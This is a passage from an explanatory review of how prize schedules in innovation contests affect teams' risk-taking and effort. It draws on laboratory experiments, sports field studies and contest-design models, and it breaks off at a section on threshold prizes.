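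*Less Risk, More Effort*, by Jacober and Santos-Pinto, shows that overconfident people can be more cautious than others. In their model, two equally able contestants first choose high or low risk and then decide how hard to work. Each overestimates their own ability without realizing it, but knows that the other is overconfident.

Without overconfidence, both contestants choose high risk because it lets them work less, which is the reason Hvide gave. An overconfident contestant believes it is the favourite, and a favourite has more to lose from luck. Low risk seems to protect its advantage, but it also makes the contest more sensitive to effort, so both contestants have to work harder. If they overestimate themselves only slightly, working less matters more to them than protecting that advantage, and they still choose high risk. They choose low risk if they overestimate themselves a lot.

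In an example with spreads of 2 and 4, contestants switch to the lower spread when each overestimates its own output by a little under 1. Just above that point, both work harder than unbiased contestants would, because luck now matters less. Once they overestimate themselves by more than 3.3, they feel so sure of winning that they work less. The main result also holds when contestants can't see each other's choice of risk. When an overconfident contestant faces an unbiased one, the overconfident one may choose the lower risk while the unbiased one chooses the higher, but the reverse never happens.

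The result probably matters less in a crowded contest, where a team has to believe that it is well ahead of its best rival, not just a typical one. Ignoring effort, a team in the ten-team contest would prefer the standard approach only if it thought itself more than about four points better than nine rivals using the standard approach. If those rivals had all chosen the bold approach, as the earlier calculation predicts, the team would need to think itself about ten points better, which is twice the spread of the standard approach and would take remarkable confidence.

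Overconfidence about one's own search can increase the spread of results. *Delusions of Grandeur and Their Benefits (and Hazards)* (Howes, Urgun and Whitmeyer, 2026) models entrepreneurs who search for a good idea, pay for every day they continue and keep the best idea they have found. Each wrongly believes that their own search tends to improve over time. Entrepreneurs give up when their current project falls too far below their previous best, and optimists tolerate a larger fall.

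Optimists therefore search for longer, which raises both the average and the variance of what they find. If entrepreneurs cared only about the quality of their ideas and not about rank, the average and the standard deviation would both equal the fall they tolerate. Someone who expects daily progress worth half the daily cost of searching tolerates a fall about 39% larger than a realist, so both measures would also be about 39% larger.

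The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they describe contestants with different beliefs. Contestants in the first think they are already ahead and want to protect their lead, while those in the second think their next attempt will go well and want to keep trying. When a team boasts, a sponsor should try to find out which of these the team believes.

### Signs that a contest will lead to gambling

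A sponsor can look for most of the conditions above before it announces a contest. It should estimate the average and spread of the best-known method and of at least one bolder alternative, and then calculate the break-even cut-off. Rough figures are enough, since in the ten-team contest the likely winning score was about five points above the break-even. The sponsor should expect gambling if several of these are true:

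- The score needed to win will probably be above the break-even cut-off. This is likely when far fewer than half of the teams can win and the bolder method's average isn't much lower.
- The field is large for the number of places. *Lowering the bar and limiting the field* (2020) finds that when there are enough applicants for each place, a less strict selection rule can reduce risk-taking without making the winners worse.
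- A team that fails completely loses no more than one that just misses a prize. Entrants with a reputation or a product to protect are in a different position from those who will disband after the contest.
- Teams can increase their spread cheaply and late, for instance by swapping in an untested component in the last week.
- Some teams start far behind, or will learn during the contest that they are behind while they still have time to change their method.
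- Most entrants are likely to use the same method, so that one team can gain by doing something else.

Teams are less likely to gamble if one team is clearly the strongest and knows it, or if most teams can win a prize with a method that already works. A sponsor that wants bold entries in those contests may have to pay for them separately.

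## Checking the prediction against experiments and field data

When the whole fund goes to one prize, every team in the ten-team contest does best by choosing the bold approach. Real contestants may not work this out, or may prefer to play safe anyway. Laboratory experiments give the clearest test because the experimenter sets the odds and can calculate the best choice. But the stakes are small, and participants don't have to invent anything. Studies of professional sport and real innovation contests partly address these limitations, though researchers have less control over the conditions.

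### Letting people buy spread

Andersson, Holm and Wengström (2016), in *Grind or Gamble?*, let contestants pay separately for effort and for a wider spread of possible scores. At the University of Copenhagen, 237 people competed in groups of three. A computer would draw each contestant's score from a range that was initially −50 to 50, with every value equally likely. Contestants could pay to move the whole range up by up to 30 points, which stood for effort. They could also pay to push both ends of the range outwards by up to 30 points, which stood for gambling. Buying x points of either cost x²/20 Danish crowns.

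Each group played five rounds under each of four prize schedules, all of which paid out 360 crowns (about $61) in total. Whether gambling paid depended on the middle prize. If three contestants start out equal and one slightly widens their range, that person's chances of finishing first and of finishing last rise by the same amount, and their chance of finishing second falls by twice as much. The gain from gambling is therefore proportional to

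first prize + third prize − 2 × second prize.

This comes to 360 under winner-take-all, zero when the prizes are evenly spaced, and −180 when two winners share the money equally, so only winner-take-all gave contestants a reason to pay for spread.

| Prizes in crowns | Effort predicted | Effort bought | Spread predicted | Spread bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360, 0, 0 | 30 | 17.5 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 210, 120, 30 | 18 | 17.3 | 0 | 4.8 |
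| 180, 180, 0 | 18 | 17.1 | 0 | 3.8 |
| 150, 120, 90 | 6 | 13.8 | 0 | 3.9 |

People bought the most spread under winner-take-all, as predicted, and the differences from the other three schedules were statistically significant. But the difference from the 210-120-30 schedule was not significant at the start of the experiment, when each group had seen only one schedule.

The effect was small. People bought about four points of spread even when it gained them nothing, so only one or two of the 5.5 points look like a response to the single prize. Compared with two equal prizes, winner-take-all widened the average contestant's range by about 3%. If a single prize widened the range of each of ten standard teams by only that much, the expected best score in the ten-team contest would rise by about a quarter of a point.

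Winner-take-all also did not make people work significantly harder than two of the other schedules. Andersson and colleagues judge it the worst of the four, but they assume a sponsor that dislikes spread in scores. A sponsor that keeps only the top entry would rank the schedules differently. If everyone made the average choice, the expected best of three scores would be 45.3 under winner-take-all, 44.7 and 44.0 under the next two schedules in the table, and 40.8 under the flattest one.

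Some of the unprofitable gambling was probably error. Participants bought less spread as they gained practice under every schedule except winner-take-all, the only one where buying it made sense. Those who did well on a short test of careful reasoning also bought less, again except under winner-take-all. A team entering a large technology prize for the first time gets no practice rounds, so its early choices may resemble those that participants made before they had much practice.

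The experiment also bears on Hvide's worry that contestants will gamble in order to work less. People who bought more effort tended to buy more spread, with a correlation of 0.29. The same person bought less effort when buying more spread only under the two equal prizes. Andersson and colleagues point out that an organiser who excludes gamblers may lose the hardest workers.

### Too little gambling and too much

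Petra Nieken tested Hvide's model more directly in a 2010 experiment that Andersson and colleagues summarise. Paired contestants first chose a low or a high spread and then chose how hard to work. In theory, both should have chosen the high spread, since it would let them save effort. Even after 27 rounds, only about half did. Those who chose it did work less, but they seemed to ignore their opponent's choice of spread when deciding how hard to work.

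In Eriksen and Kvaloy's (2015) tournaments, people made the opposite mistake and took too much risk. The best strategy was to take no risk, yet in the most competitive version fewer than 10% of people followed it in the first rounds, and most of the others took more risk as the game went on. One reason seems to be imitation, because a winner's choice in one round strongly affected what rivals did in the next. When luck plays a large part, the winner is often someone who gambled and got lucky, so copying winners spreads gambling even where it loses money on average. People took less risk when they couldn't see the winner's decisions or when there were fewer contestants.

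The number of rivals seems to affect risk-taking most when the best performer is sure to win. *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests* (Spadoni and Potters, 2018) compared contests of two and eight people, in which either the highest performance always won or a better performance only improved the odds of winning a lottery. Contestants were particularly prone to take risks in eight-person contests where the highest performance always won.

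The one-half rule helps to explain this. With two contestants and one prize, exactly half win, so a wider spread of results doesn't change a contestant's chance of winning. In a typical lottery contest, a person's chance of winning equals their share of everyone's total performance. A very good result then raises that chance by less than an equally bad one lowers it, so gambling reduces a person's average chance of winning however many people enter. A technology prize whose judges often disagree about which entry is best works a little like a lottery. If the same logic applies there, vague judging could discourage bold work even when the sponsor offers a single large prize.

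### Favourites and underdogs

The prediction that leaders play safe and followers gamble has had more laboratory tests. *Risk Taking in Winner-Take-All Competition* (Kräkel, Nieken and Przemeck, 2008) reports an experiment with 180 students in Cologne, in which each pair had a favourite and an underdog. The winner's prize was worth €10. The favourite first chose how much luck would matter by picking the range of a random number, either −2 to 2 or −4 to 4. Each player then decided whether to pay for one extra point, and the point cost the underdog more.

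If the other player's choice stayed the same, that point raised a player's chance of winning by 25 percentage points under low risk, which was worth 25 talers, and by 12.5 percentage points under high risk, which was worth 12.5 talers. Changing only the costs could therefore give the favourite three different reasons for choosing a level of risk.

| Cost of the point to favourite and underdog | Best choice for the favourite in theory | Favourites who chose high risk |
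|---|---|---|
| 22 and 24 | High risk, so that neither player pays | 82 of 150 (55%) |
| 8 and 60 | Low risk, to protect the lead | 42 of 150 (28%) |
| 8 and 24 | High risk, so that the underdog gives up | 45 of 150 (30%) |

In the first version, both players should pay under low risk and neither should pay under high risk. Each wins half the time either way, so choosing high risk saves the favourite 22 talers. Of the favourites, 55% chose high risk, which is not significantly more than the 50% expected from random choice.

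In the second version, the underdog should never pay, because the point costs 60 talers. The favourite should pay, and would then win 75% of the time under low risk and 62.5% under high risk. Most favourites chose low risk, as predicted.

The third version resembles the preemptive motive in Liu's model, where a leader gambles to push a follower out. Under low risk, both players should pay, giving the favourite an even chance of winning. Under high risk, the underdog should stop paying, raising the favourite's chance to 62.5%. Yet 70% of favourites chose low risk.

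Favourites who chose low risk may have predicted their opponents' behaviour better than the theory did. Nearly half of those who chose it in the first round expected the underdog not to pay, and across all rounds only 56 of the 105 underdogs who faced low risk did pay. Under high risk, 11 of 45 paid. At those rates, a favourite who paid would win about 62% of the time under low risk and 59% under high risk, so low risk was slightly better against these opponents.

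*Risk taking and investing in electoral competition*, by Kräkel, Nieken and Przemeck, reports a larger experiment with 720 students in which underdogs could also choose the level of risk. Underdogs chose high risk more often when their cost disadvantage was larger. This pattern was clearest when risk affected only the odds and left both players' best choice of effort unchanged. As before, favourites protected their lead when theory predicted they would, but chose high risk less often than predicted when it should have discouraged the underdog.

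The size of a lead also mattered in *Risk-taking tournaments*, a two-person experiment by Nieken and Sliwka (2010), as did the correlation between the contestants' gambles. If both gambles will succeed or fail together, a leader can guarantee staying ahead by copying the follower's gamble, but copying doesn't guarantee this when the gambles are independent. People mostly behaved as the theory predicted. Vandegrift and Brown (2003) found something similar in a forecasting contest, where people who had lost the early rounds were especially likely to switch to a high-spread strategy.

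People in these experiments chose well when they only had to see whether they were ahead or behind, but less well when the right choice depended on predicting how hard a rival would work. A sponsor can therefore put more trust in the prediction that trailing teams will gamble than in the prediction that leaders will gamble to discourage rivals.

### Racing drivers, weightlifters and other professionals

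*Optimal Risk Taking in an Uneven Tournament Game with Risk Averse Players* (Kräkel, 2007) brings together studies of professional competitors, who have careers at stake and years of practice. These studies mostly support the basic prediction. Becker and Huselid (1992) found that stock-car drivers took more risk when prizes and the gaps between them were larger. Two studies of mutual funds found that managers likely to finish behind their rivals preferred high risk, while likely winners did not. A study of professional soccer found the same difference between trailing and leading teams.

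The stock-car study is the most relevant to a sponsor because it compares prize schedules among professional competitors. However, organisers did not assign prizes to races at random. A race with a large first prize may also attract better drivers or more spectators, and either could change how people drive.

*Competitive Crowding and Risk Taking in a Tournament* (Bothner, Kang and Stuart, 2007) used crashes to measure risk-taking in NASCAR, the main American stock-car series. Drivers crashed more often when several rivals were close behind them in the season's points table. The risk of being passed in the table affected them more than the chance of moving up.

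This doesn't fit well with the idea that people who are ahead play safe, but a driver with many rivals a few points behind isn't safely ahead and may expect to lose places by driving cautiously. In a technology prize, a team in third place with five close rivals may likewise behave more like a follower than a leader.

Crashes combine two kinds of risk, more variable results for the driver and possible injury to other people. They are also an imperfect sign that a driver chose to take risks, because a careful driver can be caught in someone else's accident.

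Weightlifting avoids this last problem because lifters must announce the weight before they attempt it. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, could therefore separate what lifters attempted from what they achieved. Lifters just behind the leaders took the most risk, while those at the top and further down the ranking took less.

The cut-off argument alone suggests that the lifters furthest behind should gamble most. They may instead have thought that no realistic lift would win them a medal, much as the follower in Liu's model drops out once the gap is too large. Genakos and Pagliero also found that competitors near the top did worse than expected, although they had the most to gain from a successful lift. Knowing their rank can therefore affect how well people perform as well as how much risk they take.

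*Leading effect, risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments* studied professional teams in a two-stage competition with unequal starting conditions. It tested whether early winners would try harder, leaders would sabotage their rivals, and trailing teams would take more risk in the final stage. The data supported none of these predictions. The competitors were professionals with clear incentives, so inexperience or trivial stakes can't easily explain the result. Trailing teams in a technology prize may sometimes not take more risk either.

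### One prize or ten in a software contest

Unlike these competitors, the entrants in the Mexican software contest were trying to create a new product. Graff Zivin and Lyons ran the contest with Thermo Fisher Scientific, a large life-sciences company, and assigned the entrants' prize schedules at random. Entrants had 54 hours, from Friday evening to Sunday midnight, to show how digital technology could give small clinics and laboratories access to expensive medical equipment. The single $15,000 prize was worth about 79% of a software developer's annual income in Mexico.

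The 132 entrants were 93 individuals and 39 teams of up to three people. They signed up and formed their teams before the researchers split them into two groups of 66, so the prize schedule could not affect who entered or who worked together. Entrants competed only against others in their own group, though they knew that another group was competing under different rules. Three judges from a panel of six scored each entry without knowing which group it came from.

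The researchers then converted the judges' scores into ranks from 1 to 5, with higher numbers for better entries. In the table below, the p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the prize schedule made no difference.

| | One prize | Ten prizes | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrants who submitted something | 33% | 30% | 0.71 |
| Overall quality | 2.78 | 2.43 | 0.23 |
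| Novelty, all entries | 3.21 | 2.61 | 0.04 |
| Novelty, teams only | 3.38 | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Novelty, individuals only | 2.91 | 2.52 | 0.41 |

The single prize did not discourage people from submitting. Novelty was the only criterion for which the researchers had a clear prediction beforehand, so they did not pick it after seeing the results.

The data are consistent with anything from almost no difference in novelty to a gap of about 1.2 points. When Graff Zivin and Lyons used the judges' scores instead of ranks, novelty was only about 2.5% higher with one prize, and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.14). They suggest that judges dislike giving very different scores, which would hide a real gap. About a tenth of the gap in ranks arose because more of the single-prize entries came from teams (14 of 22, compared with 9 of 20), and teams produced more novel work under both schedules.

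Graff Zivin and Lyons's figures don't establish their conclusion that teams respond much more strongly than individuals to a single prize. The novelty gap was 0.66 for teams and 0.39 for individuals, but the difference between those gaps, 0.27, has a standard error of about 0.56. People who were more willing to gamble with money scored about 25% higher on novelty when competing for one prize, but the difference between their response and that of more cautious people is also far from statistically significant.

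In a survey after the contest, at least 80% of respondents in each group said that several prizes were better than one. So a sponsor that wants novel work can't choose a prize schedule just by asking entrants which they prefer.

### Originality during a contest and afterwards

A weekend contest shows little about how people change their approach as they learn what their rivals have done. Daniel Gross's *Creativity Under Fire* (2020) studied this in online contests for commercial logos, where the client rates designs during the contest and designers can keep submitting new ones. Gross used image-comparison software to measure how much each new design resembled the same designer's earlier ones.

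Designers who received a top rating for a design and faced little serious competition tended to make small changes to that design. They were more likely to try something original when rivals also had top-rated designs, but tended to stop submitting when there were many such rivals. A sponsor that wants originality therefore needs enough strong competition to stop the leader from settling for small improvements, but not so much that good entrants leave.

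These contests pay far less than a large technology prize, and a designer can start again in a few hours. A robotics team that has spent a year on one machine can't switch so easily, even if it learns that its design won't win. Another limitation is that the measure tracks how far a design departs from the designer's own earlier work, and doesn't show how much the quality of original designs varies.

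A sponsor that plans to hold another contest should also consider how losing affects entrants. *Successive Open Innovation Contests and Incentives* (Hofstetter, Zhang and Herrmann, 2018) argues that several prizes can be better than one in a series of contests, because people who have won nothing tend to put less effort into the next one. The Mexican contest could not show this effect because it ran only once. Its advantage in novelty might shrink if the same people entered every year and nearly all of them won nothing.

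### Using the results to plan a contest

If only half of the teams in the ten-team contest take the gamble that would serve them best, as in Nieken's experiment, the expected best score is about 84, compared with 77.7 if all ten choose the standard approach and 88.1 if all choose the bold one. A sponsor that uses only the winner would still get about 60% of the benefit of an all-bold contest. For a sponsor that needs all ten systems to work, the chance of success would fall from 79% in an all-standard contest to 9%. The first sponsor can therefore tolerate teams that respond imperfectly to the prize schedule, but the second can't rely on enough teams overlooking the advantage of gambling.

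Larger stakes could push teams either way. A company about to commit a year of engineers' time has good reason to calculate its odds more carefully than a student playing for €10. A public failure might also alarm its customers, a reason for caution that laboratory contestants don't have. The sports studies show that professionals with a lot to lose sometimes gamble, but a driver whose gamble fails can race again the next week.

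Novelty is also a poor measure of harm to others, since a new design may be safer than the one it replaces. Among these studies, only those on stock-car racing looked at risks that could physically injure other people. The Mexican result therefore doesn't show whether a single prize would make entries more dangerous in a contest on, say, autonomous driving.

A sponsor that expects many entries could follow Thermo Fisher's example and assign two prize schedules at random. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in novelty as large as the one in Mexico, it would need about 40 entries in each group, roughly twice as many as that contest received. Differences in spread are harder to detect unless they are very large. If results follow a bell curve, detecting a 25% difference in standard deviation would take about 160 entries in each group, but a threefold difference, like the one between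 the standard and bold approaches, would take only about nine.

The sponsor should also record what happened to entrants who never submitted. In Mexico, 90 of the 132 entrants did not submit, so their projects do not appear in the quality scores. If risky projects are more likely to fail before the deadline, leaving out the failed ones will make the spread in quality look smaller than it was.

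## Dividing the prize money among ranks

A sponsor that knows how much risk it wants teams to take can encourage or discourage gambling through how it divides the prize money. In the ten-team contest, the simplest change is to split the $1 million equally among more teams.

### How many equal prizes stop the gamble

Suppose one team is bold and its nine rivals are standard. With k equal prizes, the bold team wins one if no more than k − 1 rivals beat it. Its chance is

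∫ φ(z) Σ C(9, j) (1 − p)ʲ p⁹⁻ʲ dz, summed over j from 0 to k − 1.

Here p is Φ(3z − 1), as in the earlier single-prize formula, j is the number of rivals who beat it, and C(9, j) is the number of ways to choose those j rivals from the nine.

The term for j = 0 is the bold team's 20.8% chance of finishing first, and the next four terms are its chances of finishing second (5.4%), third (4.0%), fourth (3.5%) and fifth (3.4%). It finishes last 44% of the time. With the standard approach, it would have a 10% chance of each place, so every extra prize helps a standard team more than a bold one.

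| Equal prizes | Lone bold team's chance of a prize | Standard team's chance | Lone bold team's average winnings | Bold teams in equilibrium | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.8% | 10% | $208,000 | 10 | 88.1 |
| 2 | 26.2% | 20% | $131,000 | 10 | 88.1 |
| 3 | 30.2% | 30% | $101,000 | 3 | 81.9 |
| 4 | 33.7% | 40% | $84,000 | 0 | 77.7 |
| 5 | 37.1% | 50% | $74,000 | 0 | 77.7 |

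The second column of chances and the $100,000 that a standard team wins on average both describe a contest in which everyone is standard. The equilibrium column accounts for how rivals react. With two prizes, all ten teams still go bold, because a team that switched back to the standard approach would cut its chance of winning a prize from 20% to 15%. With three prizes, three teams gain by going bold, but a fourth would lose slightly. The gains are at most 0.2 percentage points, so a sponsor couldn't rely on getting exactly three bold teams.

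If it did get three bold teams, that would suit a sponsor worried about moderate outside harm. Three is better than either ten or none when each bold attempt causes between 0.89 and 1.39 points of extra harm, or about $44,000 to $69,000 at $50,000 a point.

The number of prizes matters less when they are unequal. Suppose the sponsor awards five prizes of $400,000, $250,000, $150,000, $100,000 and $100,000. Given its chances of finishing in each place, the bold team would win about $110,000 on average, so a lone team would still gamble. To discourage gambling, a sponsor has to make the first prize smaller, not just add a few small prizes below it.

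### The case for winner-take-all

A single prize may have another advantage when contestants also choose how hard to work. Kim and colleagues show that if contestants can choose their own gambles, a single prize produces at least as much average effort as any other prize schedule, for a wide range of effort costs.

Without gambling, the best prize schedule depends on how the cost of effort rises. A large first prize leads contestants to aim either very high or very low. If each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, aiming very high is expensive, and a single prize produces the least average effort of any schedule. If each extra unit costs less, a single prize produces the most average effort.

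Gambling gives contestants another way to aim high. Suppose a contestant wants a result of 1 half the time and 9 half the time. It could vary its effort, working at 1 or at 9 on the toss of a coin. Or it could always work at 5 and then take a fair gamble that adds or subtracts 4. The results are the same, but the costs differ:

| Cost of effort x | Varying the effort | Steady effort and a gamble |
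|---|---|---|
| x² | (1 + 81) / 2 = 41 | 25 |
| √x | (1 + 3) / 2 = 2 | 2.24 |

A contestant aiming for a given result will choose the least costly mix of effort and gambling. Kim and colleagues call the cost of that mix the result's "virtual cost" and show that it never rises at an increasing rate, even if the cost of effort does. High results are therefore no longer too costly to aim for, which removes the main objection to a single large prize.

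How much a sponsor gains depends on the true cost of effort. If each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, as is commonly assumed, and contestants can gamble, the prize schedule doesn't affect average effort as long as last place earns nothing. In the earlier example with a cost of x², ten contestants who can gamble average 0.22 under every such schedule. If they can't gamble, nine equal prizes raise their average effort from 0.18 to 0.31.

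A single prize still widens the spread of results. Kim and colleagues prove that it also gives the highest expected best result for most of the cost patterns they study. For a sponsor that will use only the winner, this second effect is the stronger argument for a single prize.

In Hvide's model, contestants work less when they gamble because they can take risks only by widening a bell curve of possible results, which has no lower limit. If the curve is wide enough, a contestant who does little work has nearly an even chance against one who works hard. This can't happen in Kim and colleagues' model, where results can't fall below zero. Hvide's concern that gambling reduces effort is the relevant one if teams can have a good chance of winning without doing much work.

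### Where that case is weak

Kim and colleagues assume that all contestants are equally able and that every gamble is free and fair. The bold approach in the ten-team contest is unfair, because it lowers a team's score by five points on average. Real gambles may also cost money. If each extra unit of effort costs more than the last and gambling has a small cost, a single prize becomes the worst schedule for effort, and equal prizes for everyone but last place become the best. If caution costs money instead, for instance because a team has to pay for testing, a single prize is strictly the best. Both kinds of cost are common in technology contests, so choosing between these schedules requires some knowledge of the teams' budgets.

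The model also leaves out harm to outsiders, and its main results are for a sponsor that doesn't mind spread. Kim and colleagues point out that a sponsor that dislikes spread may prefer to share the money, whatever the contestants' costs. Their example is a public research agency, which would rather support many projects than put its whole budget into one.

Sometimes contestants can't choose their luck at all, as when a prototype's performance depends on the weather on test day. Azrieli and Chambers (2024), in *Success functions in large contests*, study this case for a very large field in which a fixed fund is split equally among a fraction k of the contestants. For contestants who care only about their average winnings, the value of a little extra effort is proportional to

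f(s) / k,

where s is the amount of luck that only a fraction k of contestants exceed, and f(s) is the height of the luck distribution at that point.

When luck follows a bell curve, having fewer winners always increases effort. An extra bit of work is worth about 2.2 times as much when the top tenth share the fund as when the top half do. But if luck has "heavy tails", extreme results are much more common than under a bell curve. The winner of a single prize is then usually someone with extraordinary luck, and a little more work hardly changes the odds. Azrieli and Chambers's formula implies that for one very heavy-tailed distribution they use, Student's t with one degree of freedom, effort is highest when about 37% of contestants win. If good and bad luck are symmetric, rewarding more than half of contestants never maximizes effort.

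### When the sponsor needs several good entries

Nutz and Zhang use Seel and Strack's model, in which contestants keep gambling with what they have built, to find which prize schedule gives the best result at each rank. The table applies Nutz and Zhang's formulas to ten contestants who each start with 100. In the fair gamble, the average result is 100 under every schedule. In the losing gamble, a contestant's value falls by an average of 0.015 a day, as in the earlier example.

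| Equal prizes | Fair gamble: best result | Fair gamble: fifth-best | Losing gamble: average | Losing gamble: best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 526 | 22 | 46 | 146 |
| 5 | 198 | 117 | 79 | 122 |
| 9 | 111 | 110 | 98 | 103 |

Nutz and Zhang prove that a single prize gives the highest expected best result, whether gambling gains money, breaks even or loses money on average. If gambling loses money on average, the average result is highest when everyone except the last contestant gets an equal prize. With nine equal prizes, contestants lose about 2% of their starting value on average, compared with 54% when there is a single prize.

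In the fair gamble, a sponsor that also needs a good second entry, for example to have a backup supplier, does best by paying first and second place equally. A sponsor that needs a good fifth entry from ten contestants does best by paying the top seven, which gives a fifth-best result of 126, compared with 117 when the top five are paid equally. Contestants take less extreme gambles when more places win money, and this improves the middle-ranked results more than giving fifth place the largest possible prize would.

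If a sponsor wants "several good entries" in the sense of the highest total value from the best three, however, a single prize is still the best schedule in the fair gamble. The winner is so good that the top three average 304, compared with 247 under three equal prizes. If the sponsor needs the third-best entry to be good, three equal prizes are better, since they raise that entry's expected result from 124 to 185. A company choosing apps for a store may care about the total, while a city buying three compatible systems may need the third to be good.

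Contestants who can choose any gamble also respond to smaller changes in the prizes than the ten teams do. Adding a second equal prize did not change the ten-team contest, because the teams' only alternative to the bold approach was much more cautious. With a second equal prize, contestants who can choose any gamble take a little less risk, and the expected best result in the fair gamble falls from 526 to 395. A sponsor should therefore find out whether teams must choose between a few distinct methods or can adjust their risk gradually.

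### When the sponsor is choosing a team

Some sponsors care more about who made the winning entry than about the entry itself, because the winner will get a development contract or a job. Gambling then causes a different problem, because it lets a weak contestant win by luck. *Less Competition, More Meritocracy?* (Fang and Noe, 2022) shows that, for this reason, less competition can improve selection.

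The 2018 working paper *Lowering the bar and limiting the field* contains a simple example. Strong contestants have an average result of 5 and weak ones an average of 2, and each contestant is equally likely to be strong or weak. Contestants know their own type but not their rivals', and can take any fair gamble that keeps their result above zero. With two contestants and one winning place, the chance that the winner is strong is 5/7, or 71%. If strong contestants always beat weak ones, the chance would be 75%.

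This gap is much wider in a larger field. With ten contestants, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one is strong, but the chance that a strong one wins is still 71%, and it would be the same with a hundred. As the field grows, the winning score rises and everyone takes bigger gambles to reach it, but a weak contestant can still reach any given high score two-fifths as often as a strong one.

Weak contestants don't gamble in this way if they average only 1 and there are just two contestants. They do better by trying to beat only other weak contestants, so they take small gambles that never produce a score above 2, while strong contestants always score more than 2. If a third contestant joins, a weak contestant using this strategy could win only if both rivals were weak too, so all the weak contestants start gambling for high scores. The third contestant raises the chance of a strong winner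 from 75% to 83%, and adding more contestants can't raise it further.

Fang and Noe's remedy is to approve more contestants than there are places and choose among them by lottery. In the example with averages of 5 and 2, suppose the sponsor approves the top six of ten and draws one at random. The winner is still strong 71% of the time, but contestants now aim for scores of no more than about 6, instead of 35. The sponsor gets an equally able winner with much less gambling, but loses the very high-scoring winning entry, so this remedy would be a mistake for a sponsor that wants the result itself.

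The same reasoning can justify limiting who may enter. If outsiders are less likely than insiders to have high ability, opening a fierce internal competition to them can lower the expected quality of the winner, even though one of them might be the best candidate. This applies when the sponsor can judge ability only by scores. A sponsor that can also inspect a team's laboratory or past work can discount a lucky score.

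### When a second prize keeps a rival in the race

Sharing the money can also stop a trailing team from giving up. In Liu's extension of the *Hail Mary Pass* model, both contestants can succeed at any moment, though the follower does so at a lower rate than the leader, and the sponsor can pay something to the loser. The contest ends at the first success. Success comes sooner on average while both contestants are working, so a sponsor in a hurry wants to keep the follower working for as long as possible.

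Let H and L be the leader's and follower's yearly rates of success, B the prize fund and c each contestant's yearly cost. With two nearly equal prizes, each contestant earns about B/2 when either succeeds, so its expected income is about (H + L) × B/2 a year. If this is more than c, both will stay until the end, and a nearly equal split is best. If it is less, no split can keep both competing indefinitely, and the sponsor should give everything to the winner, because a bigger prize for winning makes the follower stay longer.

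Suppose the fund is $1 million and the success rates are 0.5 and 0.3 a year. The sponsor should choose winner-take-all if the contestants spend more than $400,000 a year. If they spend less, say $350,000, it should pay the winner just over $500,000 and the loser just under. Winner-take-all is therefore best only when the fund is small relative to the cost of taking part.

This is a useful argument for a substantial second prize in a long, expensive contest between two teams, but it isn't a good reason to make the two prizes almost equal. Contestants in this model choose whether to continue and how much risk to take, but those who continue can't slack off. Real teams can slack off, and they have little reason to work hard if losing pays nearly as much as winning.

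### How many teams to admit

The sponsor also affects each team's odds by deciding how many may compete. This has become a practical problem now that people can use AI to produce an entry quickly. *When Everyone Can Submit* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average number of competitors rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT, both in one of Kaggle's series of data-science competitions and in contests on the freelance-work site Freelancer. Each extra entry also takes the organiser time to judge.

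In one contest model, the sponsor first ranks everyone by ability and admits only the top few. It also announces the ability of the best person it turned away, so those admitted know their rivals are at least that good. Contestants then choose how well to perform, and reaching a given level of performance takes less effort for those with more ability.

In a very large field with a single prize, the expected best performance is proportional to

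m / (2m − 1),

where m is the number admitted. This is 2/3 for a shortlist of two and approaches 1/2 as the shortlist grows. A shortlist of two therefore produces a best entry 4/3 as good as an open contest does. Most of this advantage is gone with a shortlist of five, which improves on an open contest by 11%. Total performance is the same for every size of shortlist, because those admitted work harder by exactly as much as the others would have contributed.

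The sponsor doesn't need to judge ability perfectly. In simulations where 40% of the weight in each ability score was random noise, Liu and colleagues found that a shortlist of two still beat an open contest.

But contestants in this model choose only how hard to work, and luck doesn't affect their performance. Cutting the ten-team contest to two teams would lose eight attempts at a very high score. It would also remove the reason to gamble, because a bold team has only a 38% chance of beating one standard rival. Both teams would choose the standard approach, and the expected best score would fall from 88.1 to 72.8. To compensate, shortlisting would have to make the two teams about 15 points better. Shortlisting is much more promising when everyone knows which method to use and the sponsor mainly wants able people to work harder. This agrees with the TopCoder contests, where extra rivals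 lowered the top score on routine problems but not on problems that combined several fields.

A sponsor with too many entrants could instead set a quality standard and draw lots among those who meet it, as the British Academy does for some research grants. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (Valvassori Bolgè, 2026) finds that this produces the most total effort in a very large contest if measured performance closely reflects effort, because people who would have no chance against the best now have a reason to take part. When performance is a noisier measure of effort, giving the prizes to the top performers produces more effort. Total effort matters to a funder that wants a whole field to advance. But a lottery gives entrants no reason to do much better than the standard, so it is a poor choice for a sponsor that wants one outstanding entry.

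### Choosing a schedule

Most of these recommendations come from models. The Mexican software contest gives some experimental support for a single prize when the sponsor wants novelty, but it compared only two prize schedules. A sponsor should treat the table as a starting point and repeat the calculation for its own contest, using its best estimates of what teams could achieve with each method.

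| Sponsor's aim | Suggested schedule |
|---|---|
| One outstanding entry, when nobody knows the best method | A single prize and open entry; a second equal prize may cost little if teams have only a few distinct methods to choose from |
| One excellent entry, using a method that everyone knows | A single prize and a shortlist of two to five able teams |
| A good second, third or fifth entry as well as a good winner | Equal prizes for at least that many places, and sometimes for a few more |
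| Every entry working reliably | Equal prizes for enough places that the gamble stops paying, which takes four in the ten-team contest |
| The ablest team, for a later contract | A smaller field, or a lottery among more approved teams than there are places |
| The earliest success from two rivals in an expensive race | A second prize large enough to keep the trailing team working, if the fund can cover it; otherwise a single prize |
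| The most total effort from a very large field | A quality standard and a lottery if scores closely reflect effort; otherwise prizes for the top performers |
| A good winner, when bold attempts could hurt outsiders | Enough equal prizes to discourage most teams from gambling, together with safety rules |

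## Setting thresholds, deadlines and milestone prizes

The target for a threshold prize doesn't depend on how rivals perform, so each team can compare its prototype with the target and work out whether it needs to take risks to win.

### A fixed target just before the deadline

Suppose the sponsor of the ten-team contest promises $100,000 to every team that scores at least 80, for a total of $1 million if all ten succeed. Each team has time for one last piece of work. If it finishes carefully, its score will have a spread of 5 points. A bold change would lower its average score by 5 points and raise the spread to 15. The team can't go back to the old version if the change fails.

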